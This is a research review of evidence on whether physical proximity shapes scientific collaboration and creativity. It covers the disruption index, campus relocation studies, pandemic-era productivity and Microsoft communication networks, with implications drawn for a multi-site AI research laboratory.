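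Lin, Li and Wu say that the disruption index measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. For example, the most-cited reference in Watson and Crick's DNA paper is Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's competing triple-helix model, which was wrong. Among 49,077 highly cited papers with scores above 0.2, 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% expected by chance. High scores therefore seem to identify papers that give new answers to existing questions.

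They also asked 20 scientists to name disruptive and consolidating papers in their fields. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21, in the top 1% of all papers, and the consolidating ones averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. A randomly chosen disruptive nominee would outscore a randomly chosen consolidating one 83% of the time. This is good evidence that the index can separate famous extremes. It is much weaker evidence that a paper at 0.001 differs in any important way from one at −0.001, yet the distance study divides papers at zero. Even a famous paper can be important without displacing earlier work. Researchers on the index use a 1995 paper as a standard example of consolidating work, although it reported making a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theory had predicted decades earlier, and the work earned co-author Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize.

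### What this does to the remote penalty

A fault in the index distorts the comparison between onsite and distributed papers only if it affects the two groups differently. Suppose 24% of papers in both groups would score above zero if their records were complete. If the database is missing the references of 5% of each group, and those papers score above zero as a result, both shares rise to about 28%. If it is missing them for 8% of onsite papers and 3% of distributed ones, the shares become 30% and 26%, and missing data alone creates a gap of nearly four points. Lin, Frey and Wu kept only papers that gave an institution for every author, which probably removed many of the worst records.

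The decline in disruption scores over time is a more serious problem. Petersen and colleagues point out that it makes any quantity that grows over the same years seem to reduce disruption, and they give collaboration distance as an example. Comparing papers from the same year would remove faults that affect them all equally, but the distance study only separates papers from before and after 2000.

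Pooling papers from different years can make distributed teams look less disruptive even when distance makes no difference. In a hypothetical sample of 100 papers from 2001 and 100 from 2019, 30% of the earlier papers and 20% of the later ones score above zero, wherever their authors work. Distributed teams wrote 20 of the earlier papers and 50 of the later ones. Across both years, 26% of the onsite papers score above zero, compared with 23% of the distributed ones. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing teams in the same field and year, and they still find a gap.

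Comparing papers within a year doesn't remove differences in how teams cite. Distributed teams are larger, and larger teams write longer reference lists and cite themselves more. If five later papers cite a work but none of its references, and four cite both, its score is positive. Two follow-ups by the same team that cite both would raise *j* from four to six and make the score negative. A team with members in three laboratories may well produce more follow-ups than a team in one. Controlling for team size removes only part of this difference.

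Differences between countries are another reason for caution. Larrègue and Gingras found that 57.5% of papers from Iraq and 56% from Nigeria scored above zero on the disruption index in 2010, compared with 26.9% from China. They suggest that papers from small research systems may cite local work in place of widely shared references. If teams in such countries more often work in a single city, they would raise the share of onsite papers scoring above zero for reasons unrelated to distance, although author fixed effects should remove most of this effect.

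Longer reference lists, self-citation and the crude control for time probably all make the penalty look larger than it is. But controlling for the number of references could overcorrect. Leibel and Bornmann note that authors with a radical idea may have little to cite, as with the 2005 paper that introduced the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citations, which had six references. If people work on more original questions when they are together, shorter reference lists are part of the benefit of being onsite, and controlling for references would hide that part.

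Nobody appears to have published a re-analysis of the distance result. Petersen and colleagues criticise the study by name for omitting citation and reference counts, but they re-analyse only the trends with time and team size. The closest substitute is by Yu and colleagues, who controlled for references and year in another database and still found a small negative link with distance. These faults don't affect the evidence from contribution statements.

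Leibel and Bornmann's earlier review advises against basing science policy on the index until researchers understand its limits better, according to a summary from LMU Munich, where Leibel works. In *Meta Morsels 3*, Curry (2026) quotes an interview in which Funk himself concedes that citations are "far from the thing that we really want to measure".

Harry Collins told Science Media Centre Spain that scientists also cite to win favour or impress referees, and that automatic tools encourage ritual citation, which makes a paper look scholarly when nothing scientific is happening. He would study the question through interviews and by taking part in the work. He expects distance to matter less in fields such as molecular biology, where he thinks researchers have absorbed the working practices by the end of a PhD.

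His other objection, that a gap of 28% against 22% is too small to act on, is hard to reconcile with his distrust of the index. If citations are a noisy proxy and the noise is the same for both kinds of team, the real gap is larger than the measured one. So someone who distrusts the index can't use it to show that distance hardly matters. Someone who accepts the index has a stronger case that the gap is too small, because it is only 0.9 points after controls.

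### What the index would miss in safety research

Park and colleagues note that several studies find rising disruptiveness in young fields such as AI, and they regard this as a sign that the index works. They may be right, but a young field also has less earlier work to cite, and short reference lists raise scores regardless of the research's quality. A high average score for AI safety papers would therefore be hard to interpret.

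Much of the field's most useful work would score badly. Suppose a team spends months using an established set of tasks to test whether a new model can help with a cyberattack, and concludes that it can't. A company may decide whether to release the model based on that result. Of 40 later papers that cite the evaluation, perhaps 34 also cite the task set, because readers need both. Then *i* is 6 and *j* is 34, so the score is negative whatever *k* is. A study showing that a popular interpretability method gives misleading results would probably also score below zero, since anyone discussing the failure would cite the method too. The index doesn't measure whether an evaluation was right, so a careless one that missed a dangerous ability could get the same score as a careful one that found it.

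## What does being in the same place change for researchers?

Most studies of physical proximity measure who starts working with whom, whose work influences whom, and how many ideas a pair comes up with, rather than using the disruption index. In several, an accident or a random draw decided who was near whom, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than records of people who chose their own partners.

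Working in the same place could help researchers meet people they would not have looked for, pick up tacit knowledge, and have more ideas than they would when meeting on a screen. A laboratory with several sites would want to know which of these benefits it would lose, because some are easier to replace than others. For example, a week's visit may be long enough to introduce people but probably not to pass on tacit knowledge.

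### Meeting people they would not have sought out

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studies what happens when two laboratories become neighbours more or less by accident. It uses laboratory moves at the Jussieu university campus in Paris, which was full of asbestos, a material France banned from public buildings after 1996. From 1997 to 2014 a public agency emptied the campus section by section, moving laboratories at short notice and giving them little say over their new neighbours.

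Catalini matched 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010 to the buildings the laboratories occupied at the time. Laboratory moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 others. He used difference-in-differences to estimate how the moves changed the pairs' joint publishing.

In an average year, 0.4% of pairs published together. Sharing a building raised that by about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly three and a half times the average rate. Joint papers did not increase until at least two years after a move, which suggests that people were getting to know each other and that laboratories had not simply moved next to existing partners.

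The effect is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Even if all 383 pairs had been neighbours at the same time, a 1.5-point increase would mean about six more collaborating pairs a year on a campus with 3,750 research-active professors.

New neighbours also seem to have replaced other partners. While laboratories were away from their original buildings, the share of campus addresses on their papers that belonged to partners in the same building rose by 1.6 percentage points. The share belonging to partners elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. Catalini suggests that the agency placed laboratories beside worse matches than they would have chosen themselves. Choosing neighbours more carefully might work better, but the case shows that moving researchers can change who works with whom without increasing collaboration overall.

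Salazar Miranda and Claudel (2021), in *Spatial proximity matters*, studied the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where renovations and new buildings moved researchers around between 2005 and 2015. Pairs in the same building wrote 1.8 more papers per hundred pairs each year than pairs in different buildings. Comparing each pair with itself before and after a move reduced the gap to 0.8, so more than half of the original gap came from people who would have worked together anyway. Even at that rate, someone who moves into a building with 100 new colleagues would write almost one extra paper a year with them.

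The timing of the gain weakens this evidence. Salazar Miranda and Claudel estimated that joint papers had already risen by 0.8 per hundred pairs in the year of the move, and by 2.7 three years later. A paper takes about a year to get from submission to publication, so most pairs who published together in the year they moved must have started working together before the move. The study found no rise in joint papers before the moves, but that check would miss papers still in progress. It also looked at each building separately, so it could not count collaborations that people dropped elsewhere on campus.

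Nobody randomised the moves in Paris or at MIT, but *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, randomised which researchers shared a room, though for only 90 minutes. In early 2012, Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events. Boudreau and colleagues assigned about 400 people to breakout rooms, where they read one another's posters and talked. Of the possible pairs who had shared a room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had attended the same evening in different rooms.

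That is an increase of 75%, but it comes from very few people. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about eleven would have done so without the session, so the result depends on roughly eight extra pairs. It is statistically significant at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the model. The result also covers only joint applications, which are plans to do research.

The three studies differ on who gains most from meeting. In Paris, the chance of collaborating rose by 1.8 points for laboratories whose papers had few keywords in common and by 0.6 points for similar laboratories. However, the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that they differ. At MIT, pairs in the same field gained more than pairs in unrelated fields. At Harvard, the effect was strongest for people working in the same clinical area.

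*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study of the Harvard event, may explain the difference. It used electronic badges to record who talked to whom, then tracked publications for six years. Pairs who talked and had some interests in common wrote 1.2 more papers together, while pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer and cited each other less. Lane and colleagues think that people from the same field may see each other as competitors. So the best introductions may be between people who have enough in common to follow each other's work but would not have met at conferences.

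The direction of that estimate is more credible than its size. An average of 1.2 extra papers per pair is hard to believe as the effect of one evening, because Boudreau and colleagues put the chance that any two members of the medical school's faculty publish together in a given year at 0.06%.

### Passing on know-how

Researchers can learn from each other without ever writing a paper together. Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, tried to measure this by surveying scientists in 2018 who had published papers in 2015 in 15 fields. They picked two works that each paper cited and asked how much each work had influenced the research, on a scale from 1 (the paper would have been much the same without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project). They received ratings for about 12,000 cited works.

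Authors rated work from other departments at their own institution as the most influential, followed by work from their own department, and then work from elsewhere in the same city or country. The odds of a higher influence rating were 1.8 times as high when they knew the work's author personally, 1.7 times as high when they had heard about the work in a presentation, and only 1.1 times as high when they had found it in a database search.

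Duede and colleagues measured intellectual distance with a language model that scores how similar two papers' titles and abstracts are. They report that sharing an institution multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 8.6 when two papers have a similarity of zero. In their model, the multiplier falls to about 4.9 at a similarity of 0.5 and about 2.8 at 1. Sharing an institution therefore seems to matter most when colleagues work on different things.

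The study is a survey, so it can't show that proximity caused the influence. Response rates ran from 13% in oncology to 34% in the history and philosophy of science, and the survey did not cover computer science. Authors also rated only works they had cited, which could bias the results. People routinely cite papers similar to their own, whether or not they learned much from them, but they have less reason to cite a very different paper by a colleague on campus unless it shaped their work. If so, the dissimilar campus papers they do cite would look influential even if most unrelated work on campus influenced nobody.

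Influence on a paper also differs somewhat from tacit knowledge. The classic evidence on tacit knowledge comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the 1970s studied physicists trying to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. He found no laboratory that had succeeded from written instructions alone. Every successful laboratory had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. This is good evidence that written instructions can be insufficient, but the study covered few laboratories and doesn't show that researchers need to share a building permanently.

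Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes (2023), in *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic*, surveyed physicists who had lost their usual meetings. In about a third of the 56 answers to the follow-up survey, physicists stressed the harm to newcomers, although the questions did not mention newcomers. Collins and colleagues argue that established scientists can rely for years on trust they built in person, so the full damage might take a generation to appear. The sample is small, and they wrote the paper to argue against replacing conferences with video calls. But the concern about newcomers fits the laser case, since people who already have the know-how lose less when they stop meeting.

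### Generating ideas together

The contribution statements showed that researchers in distributed teams help conceive the research less often than those in onsite teams, possibly because it is harder to come up with ideas over a video call. Brucks and Levav (2022) tested this explanation in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*. About 300 pairs had five minutes to think of creative uses for an everyday product and then picked their best idea. Half of the pairs sat in the same room, and the other half talked by video from separate rooms.

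The pairs in the same room each came up with about 17 ideas, and the video pairs about 15. Judges rated about eight ideas from each in-person pair as creative, and about seven from each video pair. Brucks and Levav then repeated the comparison with nearly 1,500 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries. The engineers worked on product ideas for their employer, and again the video pairs had fewer ideas.

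Video pairs were no worse than in-person pairs at choosing which idea to pursue, and some evidence suggested they chose better. Eye-tracking data may explain why video affects generating ideas and choosing among them differently. People on a call looked at their partner's face more and around the room less, and Brucks and Levav argue that this narrower visual focus also narrows the search for ideas. Narrow focus should do little harm, and may help, when people are comparing a few options.

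The experiments are the cleanest evidence on any of the three mechanisms, but the tasks were short. A research team may discuss a question for months, in meetings, documents and conversations after the meeting, and can save brainstorming for the next visit. A loss of two ideas out of 17 in five minutes is therefore weak evidence that the team ends up with a worse research question.

The result also may not apply to other remote tools. *Getting with the times*, a review of research on virtual group decisions, reports that groups typing to each other by chat or email produce more ideas than groups that meet, because nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. It also reports that virtual teams tend to make worse decisions than teams that meet in person. Brucks and Levav found the opposite on both counts. The difference may come from the medium, since people on a video call still have to wait their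 turn even though they don't share a room. It may also come from the task, since choosing among a pair's own ideas is easier than pooling what a whole committee knows. A distributed team might therefore benefit from collecting ideas in a shared document before meeting.

### How much can visits replace?

If proximity mainly helps researchers meet, they may not need to stay close afterwards. In Paris, the 248 pairs of laboratories that the moves separated showed no significant drop in collaboration. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes from this and other work that proximity matters for starting and consolidating a relationship but much less for maintaining it.

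The Paris evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. After separation, the estimated chance of collaborating rises slightly, while a count model estimates about 36% fewer joint papers, but neither estimate differs reliably from zero. Separated pairs also produced fewer papers in the most-cited quarter, while new neighbours produced more. Catalini takes this to mean that acquaintances can keep collaborating at a distance but put less effort into improving each joint project. Research interests also drifted apart. Laboratories that had been neighbours for five years or more cited literature that was 20% more similar than before, and the overlap shrank again after separation.

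Cheaper travel seems to restore some of the collaboration that distance prevents. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé studied chemists in American cities that Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, connected with new routes from 1993 to 2012. Collaborations between chemists at the two ends of a route rose by about 50% and their projects became more novel, according to a 2018 National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations*. The study's estimates of the increase range from 30% to 110%. An earlier version of the paper found that younger scientists, and those more productive than their local peers, responded most.

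Airlines don't choose routes at random, and a city that attracts a new route may also be hiring chemists, so part of the rise could have happened anyway. Still, the flights didn't change where the chemists worked or how well they could phone or email each other. If lower fares did cause the increase, people who live far apart were missing out on projects they wanted to do, and a few trips were enough to start them.

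Together with the 90-minute sessions at Harvard, this is reasonable evidence that short meetings can provide many of the introductions researchers need. There is much less evidence that visits can replace sitting beside an experienced colleague for a year. The physicists in Collins and colleagues' study had been travelling to about five conferences a year, and they reported only about 1.25 useful new relationships a year from them. When travel stopped, 34 of the 35 gravitational-wave scientists who answered the follow-up reported no new working relationships in six months. At the earlier rate, the group would have formed about 22. Some of the missing relationships may only have been delayed, but video calls did not replace them in that time.

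### Scientists who lost their colleagues

*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no sign that losing local colleagues, even excellent ones, reduced the output of the scientists who stayed. When the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from 1933, some university departments lost several of their best scientists and others lost nobody. The study compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained in each. The result is evidence against the idea that having good colleagues nearby makes everyone more productive.

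In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied how the early deaths of 112 leading life scientists affected their co-authors. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The decline depended mostly on how close a co-author's research topics were to the deceased scientist's, and much less on whether the two had worked in the same place.

Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, followed economics and finance professors who had worked at a top-25 university. In the 1970s, a given professor published more while at an elite university. This advantage shrank in the 1980s and disappeared by the 1990s, which they attribute to the falling importance of having productive colleagues nearby. Waldinger's result doesn't fit easily with the obvious explanation, cheaper communication, because if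 good colleagues nearby mattered before email, they should have mattered in 1933.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies in Paris, at MIT and at Harvard measure who works with whom, while these three measure how much each person produces. Proximity can change whom people work with without changing how much they produce. A chemist who loses a good neighbour can write the next paper with someone else, much as the Paris laboratories gave up some distant partners when they gained new neighbours.

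The results also depend on who was studied. Waldinger's scientists already held university posts, and the professors in the American study had been hired by an elite university. Both groups had finished their training and had colleagues elsewhere they could write to. Waldinger's earlier paper, *Quality Matters* (2010), found that the same dismissals did harm doctoral students in mathematics departments that lost professors. He estimated that a one-standard-deviation fall in the quality of a department's professors made its students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely ever to become full professors.

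Senior researchers can apparently keep working well without strong colleagues in the building, provided they stay in contact with people who work on the same problems. Students can't, because they don't yet have the know-how or the contacts. However, doctoral students also lost their supervisors, so the harm may come from worse supervision in general rather than from the absence of everyday contact.

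None of the three studies measures breakthroughs as the disruption index defines them, or whether people changed research direction. Colleagues could influence which questions a scientist works on without changing the scientist's yearly output. In Paris, the literature that neighbours cited increasingly overlapped, which suggests that this happens.

### Proximity in AI research

Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024), in *Proximity Matters*, found that distance still matters for who works with whom in AI, even though AI researchers share code, data and papers online, often within hours, and don't need a bench as chemists do. The study covers 45,738 publications up to 2019 with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning" in the title, abstract or keywords, by about 154,000 authors in 162 countries. It includes conference papers, which makes it a better record of AI than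 journal articles alone.

One study estimated how the distance between two authors' institutions in one three-year period relates to their chance of publishing together in a later two-year period. When the distance was 10% greater, the chance was 3% to 7% lower. In the worldwide estimate, increasing the distance from 100 km to 5,000 km lowers the odds by about four fifths for two people with no co-authors in common. Being in different countries lowers the odds by a further 29%. Among Canadian authors, three quarters of the collaborations were between people less than 7 km apart, although that sample has only about 80 collaborating pairs.

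Shared contacts offset some of the effect of distance. Toobaee and colleagues score how strongly two authors are connected through other people. Suppose Dana and Eli have each written two papers with Farah, who has published four in all. Farah then adds (2 × 2) / 4 = 1 to their score. The score matters more the further apart the two authors are, and in the worldwide estimates the effect of distance disappears once a pair has about two connections like Farah.

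This could mean that an introduction from a shared colleague works as well as living in the same city. But the score also rises if Dana, Eli and Farah have all written a paper together, and the model has no separate term for earlier joint work. Much of the effect may therefore come from old partners who kept collaborating after one of them moved, which would fit the evidence from Paris. Either way, distance seems to be a larger obstacle to a first AI project than to a second.

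Similarity of research topics predicted AI collaborations better than distance did. People in the same city may work together because they meet or because local institutions hire people with similar interests, and this study had no forced relocations, like those caused by asbestos in Paris, to help separate the two explanations. The data also end before the pandemic made video calls routine.

The most important limitation is that the study covers partnerships that researchers mostly chose for themselves, usually without a common employer. A laboratory with several sites can assign two people to a project even if they would never have met otherwise, so distance should prevent fewer of its collaborations than these figures suggest. Toobaee and colleagues did not measure the quality of the resulting papers.

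## What happened to research when the pandemic sent scientists home?

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic closed universities and company offices across much of the world, and colleagues who had worked near each other for years had to work apart. Unlike the distributed teams in the citation studies, hardly any of them had chosen to. But schools, laboratories and conferences closed in the same weeks, so a scientist who got less done may have been affected more by the loss of childcare than by distance from colleagues.

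### Hours lost in the first weeks

For *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020) emailed a survey to 400,000 scientists in the United States and Europe on 13 April 2020. Within a week, 4,535 faculty members and heads of research groups had completed it. Their average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4. Most of the lost time was research time, which fell by 24%, while teaching time fell by 2%.

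Changes in research time varied widely around the average, and 21% of respondents were spending more time on research than before. Biochemists, biologists and chemists had lost 30% to 40% of their research time, while mathematicians, statisticians, computer scientists and economists had lost the least. Losses differed between fields by as much as fourfold, which implies that the least affected fields lost perhaps 10%.

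Having young children affected scientists' research time more than any other personal characteristic. Northwestern University's *Work during COVID* (2020) found that scientists with a child under five lost an extra 16% of their research time, or 17% in the published version. Sheltering at home meant that children were at home too, and Dashun Wang, one of the survey's authors, said that people had overlooked the "stark difference between work-from-home and shelter-at-home".

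Whether a scientist's own institution had closed hardly predicted the loss, but this does not mean that leaving the building did no harm. About 91% of respondents reported a closure, which leaves only about 400 people to compare them with, and they were living through the same lockdowns. The comparison between fields also captures much of the effect of closure, because a closed building disrupts a chemist's work far more than an economist's.

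### The projects nobody started

*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey in January 2021 with a new sample. Scientists were then working 2.2 hours a week less than before the pandemic, compared with 7.1 hours less in April 2020. But 27% had started no new research project in 2020, up from 9% in 2019.

About a third of respondents had worked on COVID-19, and they reported almost no change in output of any kind. The rest had started 36% fewer projects, or about two in a year instead of their usual three. Across both groups, the decline was roughly a quarter. This overall figure may reflect the pandemic's effect on a typical scientist better than the 36% does, because people with ideas and time to spare may have been the ones who moved into COVID-19 research, which would make the decline among the rest look larger.

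Among scientists not working on COVID-19, new publications fell by 9%, submissions by 15% and new projects by 36%, so the drop was largest at the earliest stage of research. This fits Lin, Frey and Wu's argument that distance does the most harm while an idea is still forming. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people with less time and more worries finish existing work before starting anything new.

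The number of new projects fell by about the same amount in every field, except for a modest difference among biochemists. This is the best clue to the cause. If closed laboratories had been the main reason, bench scientists should have started far fewer projects than economists, so whatever stopped people from starting projects was common to all fields. One possible cause is the loss of face-to-face meetings. Gao and colleagues also list extra teaching, psychological strain, scarcer funding for work outside COVID-19 and uncertainty about the coming months.

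They then looked for the same effect in about 9.5 million articles and preprints from 2019 and 2020 by counting new co-authorships, meaning pairs of authors who had not published together before. On papers unrelated to COVID-19, the share of pairs that were new fell by about 5%, equivalent to a drop from 40% to 38%, for example. This probably understates the loss, since many of the 2020 papers came from collaborations that began before the pandemic. The fall was larger among preprints posted in the second half of 2020.

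The share of new pairs of collaborators on COVID-19 papers rose by about 40%. These scientists lived under the same restrictions as others, although some probably kept access to their laboratories. They shared an urgent problem, and many had new funding to work on it. Being apart evidently doesn't stop people from forming partnerships when they have a strong enough reason to.

It is unclear what counts as a new project in the survey, and people who felt strongly about their situation may have been more likely to answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and describe their results as correlations.

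### What became of the missing work

*Surprising Resilience of Science During a Global Pandemic* (Ahrabian, Rusti and colleagues, 2024) found that the 1,000 institutions that had published most produced 12% to 14% more papers in the second half of 2020 than their 2010 to 2019 trend predicted. By late 2022 they were back within 4% of the trend. In April 2020, respondents to the first survey had instead expected to publish 13% fewer papers over 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic.

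Scientists stuck at home seem to have written up material they already had. Dotson (2026), in *Review articles during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a rise in review articles, which can be written without a laboratory. If scientists were working through a backlog, the shortage of papers should have appeared after it ran out, in 2022 or 2023, when projects that weren't started in 2020 would otherwise have been published.

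There are signs of such a shortage. Rousseau, Garcia-Zorita and Sanz-Casado (2025), in *The long shadow of COVID-19*, followed fourteen highly productive countries through three databases. Output peaked in 2021 and then fell for two years in most Western countries, and in Japan and Brazil. It fell even when they excluded the life sciences, so the end of the COVID-19 publishing boom isn't the only cause. But output kept growing in China and India, which also had lockdowns, so something else must explain the difference between the two groups. It is also hard to tell whether output fell because a backlog ended abruptly or because of an ordinary squeeze on university budgets.

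Journal submissions show changes in research output earlier than published papers do. *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity* (Meirmans, Postma and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly data on 233,289 manuscripts submitted from 2012 to mid-2023 to 25 journals in ecology and evolution, a field that produced few papers on COVID-19. Submissions had been growing by about 2% a year. They jumped by 11% when the pandemic began, then declined.

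Submissions fell by about 11% a year. Meirmans and colleagues describe the decline as 13% a year because their model measures it relative to the earlier growth. By early 2023 the journals were receiving roughly a quarter fewer manuscripts than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. The true shortfall is probably somewhat smaller, because growth had already been slowing before 2020. Acceptance rates ended up close to their earlier level, so editors did not compensate for the drop by lowering their standards.

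This is the longest record that bears directly on the missing projects, and it fits what Gao and colleagues feared. It isn't proof, because nobody appears to have tracked whether individual scientists who started fewer projects went on to write fewer papers. Ecologists also depend on field trips and living specimens, and authors may have sent their manuscripts to journals outside the 25.

### More distant teams and fewer early citations

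Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, looked for lasting changes in 1.6 million arXiv preprints posted from 2000 to 2023 by teams of two to thirty authors. They calculated the average distance between the authors' institutions for each preprint, which had been growing for two decades and rose sharply after 2021. The share of partnerships across institutions had been falling since about 2015 but began rising at the same point.

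Venturini and colleagues also counted the citations each preprint received in its first year. For work unrelated to COVID-19, this number rose until 2020 and then declined. They conclude that remote work widened scientists' networks but weakened their research, because video calls can't replace spontaneous meetings.

*Physics World* reported a stronger result in *Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact, study suggests*, stating that citations generally fall as the distance between co-authors increases. Venturini and colleagues did plot citations against distance, but they interpreted the plot as showing a "preferred range" of distance in which preprints do better, and they reported no steady decline. The points for 2020, when more scientists were at home than in any other year, mostly lie above those for earlier periods, though early COVID-19 papers pull them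 up. The data do show that distance rose and citations fell in roughly the same years, but that is a much weaker finding than a link between the two.

The result surprised Lingfei Wu. He told *Physics World* that he would have expected the move to remote collaboration to raise impact, as distance had in his own data. He gave the Human Genome Project as an example of high-impact work by a large distributed team.

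The fall in early citations could have causes other than distance. If scientists in most Western countries wrote fewer papers in 2022 and 2023, everyone's work would have received fewer early citations. Some first-year citations also come from people who heard a talk, and for a long while there were few talks. Much of what scientists posted in 2020 and 2021 may also have come from old data and half-abandoned projects, which would attract less interest wherever the authors worked.

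### Why a trend cannot isolate remote work

A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group, because the pandemic disrupted nearly every research site at once. Much also changed besides where people worked.

Closed laboratories and childcare explain much of the early loss of research time. Switching topics complicates any measure based on citations. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025) describes a study of more than 25 million papers in which the impact of new work fell steeply the further researchers moved from their earlier work, including for people who turned to COVID-19. The effect of illness is harder to assess because Gao and colleagues didn't ask about health. But in *COVID-19 and the academy*, a survey of university scientists in the United States, worry about catching the disease was the third most common way in which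 home life had harmed research, after a lack of uninterrupted time and unexpected childcare.

The spread of generative AI also complicates the interpretation of data that run past 2022. *Return of the solo author* (2026), a study of how these tools are changing authorship, examines how the share of single-author papers changed around 2020. It cautions that its data run to 2023 and so cover both the pandemic and the AI transition of 2022. The same caution applies to Venturini and colleagues' preprints, about a quarter of which are in computer science.

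### Narrower networks inside companies

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues used Microsoft's American employees who already worked from home before the pandemic as a comparison group. These employees made up 18% of the company's American staff, according to Holtz (2021) in *The Effects of Remote Work*. Because the order to work from home did not change where they worked, Yang and colleagues could use difference-in-differences to remove the effects of the crisis itself. The data cover the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 employees from December 2019 to June 2020.

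Yang and colleagues estimate that remote work by itself cut the time spent in meetings and calls by 5%, so the extra meetings many people remember from 2020 came from the crisis. Without the comparison, the trend would wrongly suggest that remote work caused them.

Remote work also cut the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter. They added fewer new contacts each month and dropped fewer old ones. Much of the effect came from colleagues being remote, so someone who returned to a half-empty office would recover only part of what they had lost.

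The method depends on the crisis affecting both groups equally, which is doubtful in some cases. For example, parents sent home in March may have been less likely to have a separate office than parents who had worked from home for years. Three months of remote work is also too short to show whether people would eventually have found new ways to keep in touch.

*Dynamic Silos* (Zuzul, Pahnke and colleagues, 2025) covers far more organisations with a weaker design. It uses the senders and recipients of about 360 billion emails in 4,361 organisations to compare each month of 2020 with the same month of 2019. The main measure, modularity, is the share of email that stays within clusters of people who often write to each other, minus the share expected to do so by chance. In an organisation with two equally busy clusters, half of the email would stay inside them by chance. If 90% stays inside,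 modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Modularity rose across the organisations after March 2020. At Microsoft, which Zuzul and colleagues studied in more detail, it went from 0.807 in February to 0.820 in March, whereas it barely changed between the same months of 2019. Because most email stays inside clusters, a rise of 0.013 means a proportionally larger drop in the small share that crosses between them.

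One of the seven Microsoft divisions in the study, which included the staff who ran the company's control centre during the crisis, showed the opposite pattern. Its employees reduced contact within their own group while keeping and adding links to others. Like the COVID-19 researchers who found new co-authors, they had a pressing reason to talk to outsiders, and working from home didn't prevent it.

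The two studies seem to disagree about stability. Yang and colleagues found that remote work made people's contacts more static, while Zuzul and colleagues found that employees moved between clusters more often than in 2019. The results probably differ because Zuzul and colleagues had no comparison group, so their figures include the effects of every reorganisation that the crisis forced on a company. Yang and colleagues tried to remove those effects.

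### What narrower networks say about output

Neither study measured output. Zuzul and colleagues point out that tighter groups could share know-how faster and get more done, or could miss outside ideas and innovate less. Yang and colleagues expect the effects on innovation to take years to measure. The asbestos removal in Paris is a reason for caution about inferring output from networks, since it changed whom researchers worked with while their partnerships elsewhere on campus shrank. A narrower network can accompany lower, unchanged or, for a while, higher output.

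Longer hours are just as ambiguous. Microsoft staff worked longer days at home, and Holtz suggests they may have become less productive and needed the extra hours, worked during the time they used to spend commuting, or spread the same work over a day with more breaks.

Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2023), in *Work from Home and Productivity*, measured the output of over 10,000 skilled staff at an Indian technology company. Staff worked longer hours, their output fell slightly, and their output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. The fall in output per hour comes mostly from the longer hours, and it would be smaller if some of those hours were breaks. Staff also spent more time on meetings and coordination and had fewer uninterrupted hours. An earlier version of the paper, *Work from Home & Productivity*, reports a larger fall among employees with children at home, so childcare distorted the results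 even in work that needs only a computer.

### What carries over to research done on computers

Researchers who test AI models or study their inner workings did not need physical labs, so lab closures are not a confounder for them. Computer scientists were among those who lost the least research time in April 2020. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects*, a later survey of 797 early-career researchers, found a similar pattern. Of those in the mathematical sciences, 22% had spent less time on research, compared with 56% in the physical sciences, though the first group had only 27 people. The early collapse in research time and the decline in ecology submissions are therefore weak evidence about AI research.

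The fall in new projects carries over much better because it appeared in every field, including those where scientists could take all their equipment home. So does the evidence from Microsoft and the Indian company, where staff did most of their work on computers. University scientists and Microsoft staff kept up their existing work and contacts, but the scientists started fewer new projects and links between groups at Microsoft weakened.

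The 36% fall in new projects reflects the simultaneous loss of offices, visits and conferences, along with closed schools and fear of infection. Staff at a laboratory with several sites would keep their offices, visits and conferences and lose only daily contact with people at the other sites, so distance alone should do much less harm. But 2020 may understate the harm in one way, because the scientists and engineers who went home had built up trust and contacts over years, which staff at a newly opened site full of strangers would lack.

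The Microsoft result also raises a problem for a hub-and-spoke laboratory that keeps each team whole. When Microsoft's staff went home, contact within teams held up well, but contact between groups shrank. A laboratory with whole teams in different cities would protect contact within each team but find contact between teams hardest to keep.

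## What does it cost to split one team between sites?

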